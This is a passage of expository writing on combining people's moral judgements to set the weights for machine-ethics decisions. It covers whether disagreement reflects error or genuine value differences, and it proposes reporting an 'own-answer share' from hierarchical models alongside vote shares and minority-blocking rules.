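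*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) objects that combining people's moral judgements may not cancel out their errors. It contrasts this with Francis Galton's 1907 report that the combined guesses at a contest came very close to the true weight of an ox. The paper cites the widespread prejudice against Roma people in parts of Europe and the past acceptance of slavery in the United States. In such cases, people err in the same direction, so averaging preserves their errors.

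The comparison with the ox also assumes that there is one right answer for everybody, which the hierarchical model can't test. The group mean could be an estimate of a shared moral truth, with each person's distance from it a mistake, or it could simply be an average of people whose values differ. Both interpretations fit the same model and predict the same choices, so collecting more ordinary answers couldn't show which is correct.

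Repeating questions helps a little, because it separates momentary slips from lasting differences. In the study by Boerstler and colleagues, people's models resembled their own earlier models more than they resembled other people's, so at least some of the disagreement lasts. But a lasting difference can still come from a factual mistake. Suppose one respondent in the kidney survey always ranks heavy drinkers last because he wrongly believes that transplants rarely work for them, and another does so because she thinks they deserve less. They make the same choices, but only his would change if a doctor explained the facts.

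Designers can partly test whether disagreement comes from error or from a real difference in values by giving people relevant facts, letting them discuss the dilemmas and then asking again. Freedman and colleagues similarly recommend that whoever sets priorities should be able to get expert advice, for instance on the prognosis for skin cancer in remission. Disagreement that disappears once people know the facts probably came from error, but any that remains could still come from either source.

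A narrower version of the argument holds even if there is no shared moral truth. Some answers are mistakes by the respondent's own standards, as when Ines tapped the wrong picture. Combining many people's answers reduces the effect of random mistakes on the group average, so the average measures people's views more accurately, though the views themselves don't improve.

A designer also has to choose whether to treat the combined output as an estimate of the correct moral weights or as a fair vote. If all lasting disagreement were error around one answer, the group mean would be the best estimate of everyone's correct weights, and letting a minority decide its share of disputes would mean deliberately acting on mistakes. If people's values really differ, the minority has a claim to be heard and no special reason to defer to the mean.

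### What to report beside the decision

The same decision can rest on broad agreement, on a narrow majority, or mostly on guesses about people who answered very little. A designer should therefore publish the estimated vote share and the spread of people's score differences, together with a measure of how far the ballots rest on their voters' own answers. A hierarchical model already contains what this measure needs:

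own-answer share = 1 − (remaining variance of the person's score difference / variance across the group)

The remaining variance is the model's uncertainty about that person after seeing their answers. For a single weight, the share is simply one minus the amount of shrinkage. The measure shows why the vote share is not enough. In Dora's group, short and long questionnaires would produce these reports on a dilemma in which only age differs:

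| Reported figure | Few answers per person | Many answers per person |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score difference in favour of the young | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Standard deviation across people | 1 | 1 |
| Estimated share in favour of the young | 69% | 69% |
| Own-answer share of each ballot | 20% | 80% |

Only the last row shows that other people's answers largely determine the ballots in the first column. The figure has to be calculated for each dilemma, because someone can answer many questions about age and none about pregnancy. For Emil's weight on pregnancy, the figure would be 32 percent, all of it from his answers about infants.

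A designer should also say whether the decision would change under a different rule or scale, as it did for Ana, Ben and Carla. Repeating a few questions would let the designer estimate how often people change their answers.

*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* studies which options a society should consent to. When a society rules one out, the paper requires an explanation that goes beyond percentages and identifies the voters or the better options responsible. Under its rule for protecting minorities, a group can block an option if all its members disapprove of it and all prefer a large enough share of the other options to it. A group with 30 percent of the voters must prefer more than 70 percent of all the options to the one it wants to block.

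The rule is of little use when a car is about to crash, because only a majority can block one of two outcomes and the car cannot refuse both. It is more useful earlier, when designers are choosing among policies for the car and can name the groups that objected to each. But if hierarchical models vote on those policies, a named group may include people whose objections were inferred mostly from other people's answers. The report should therefore also state what share of the group's estimates comes from its members' own answers.
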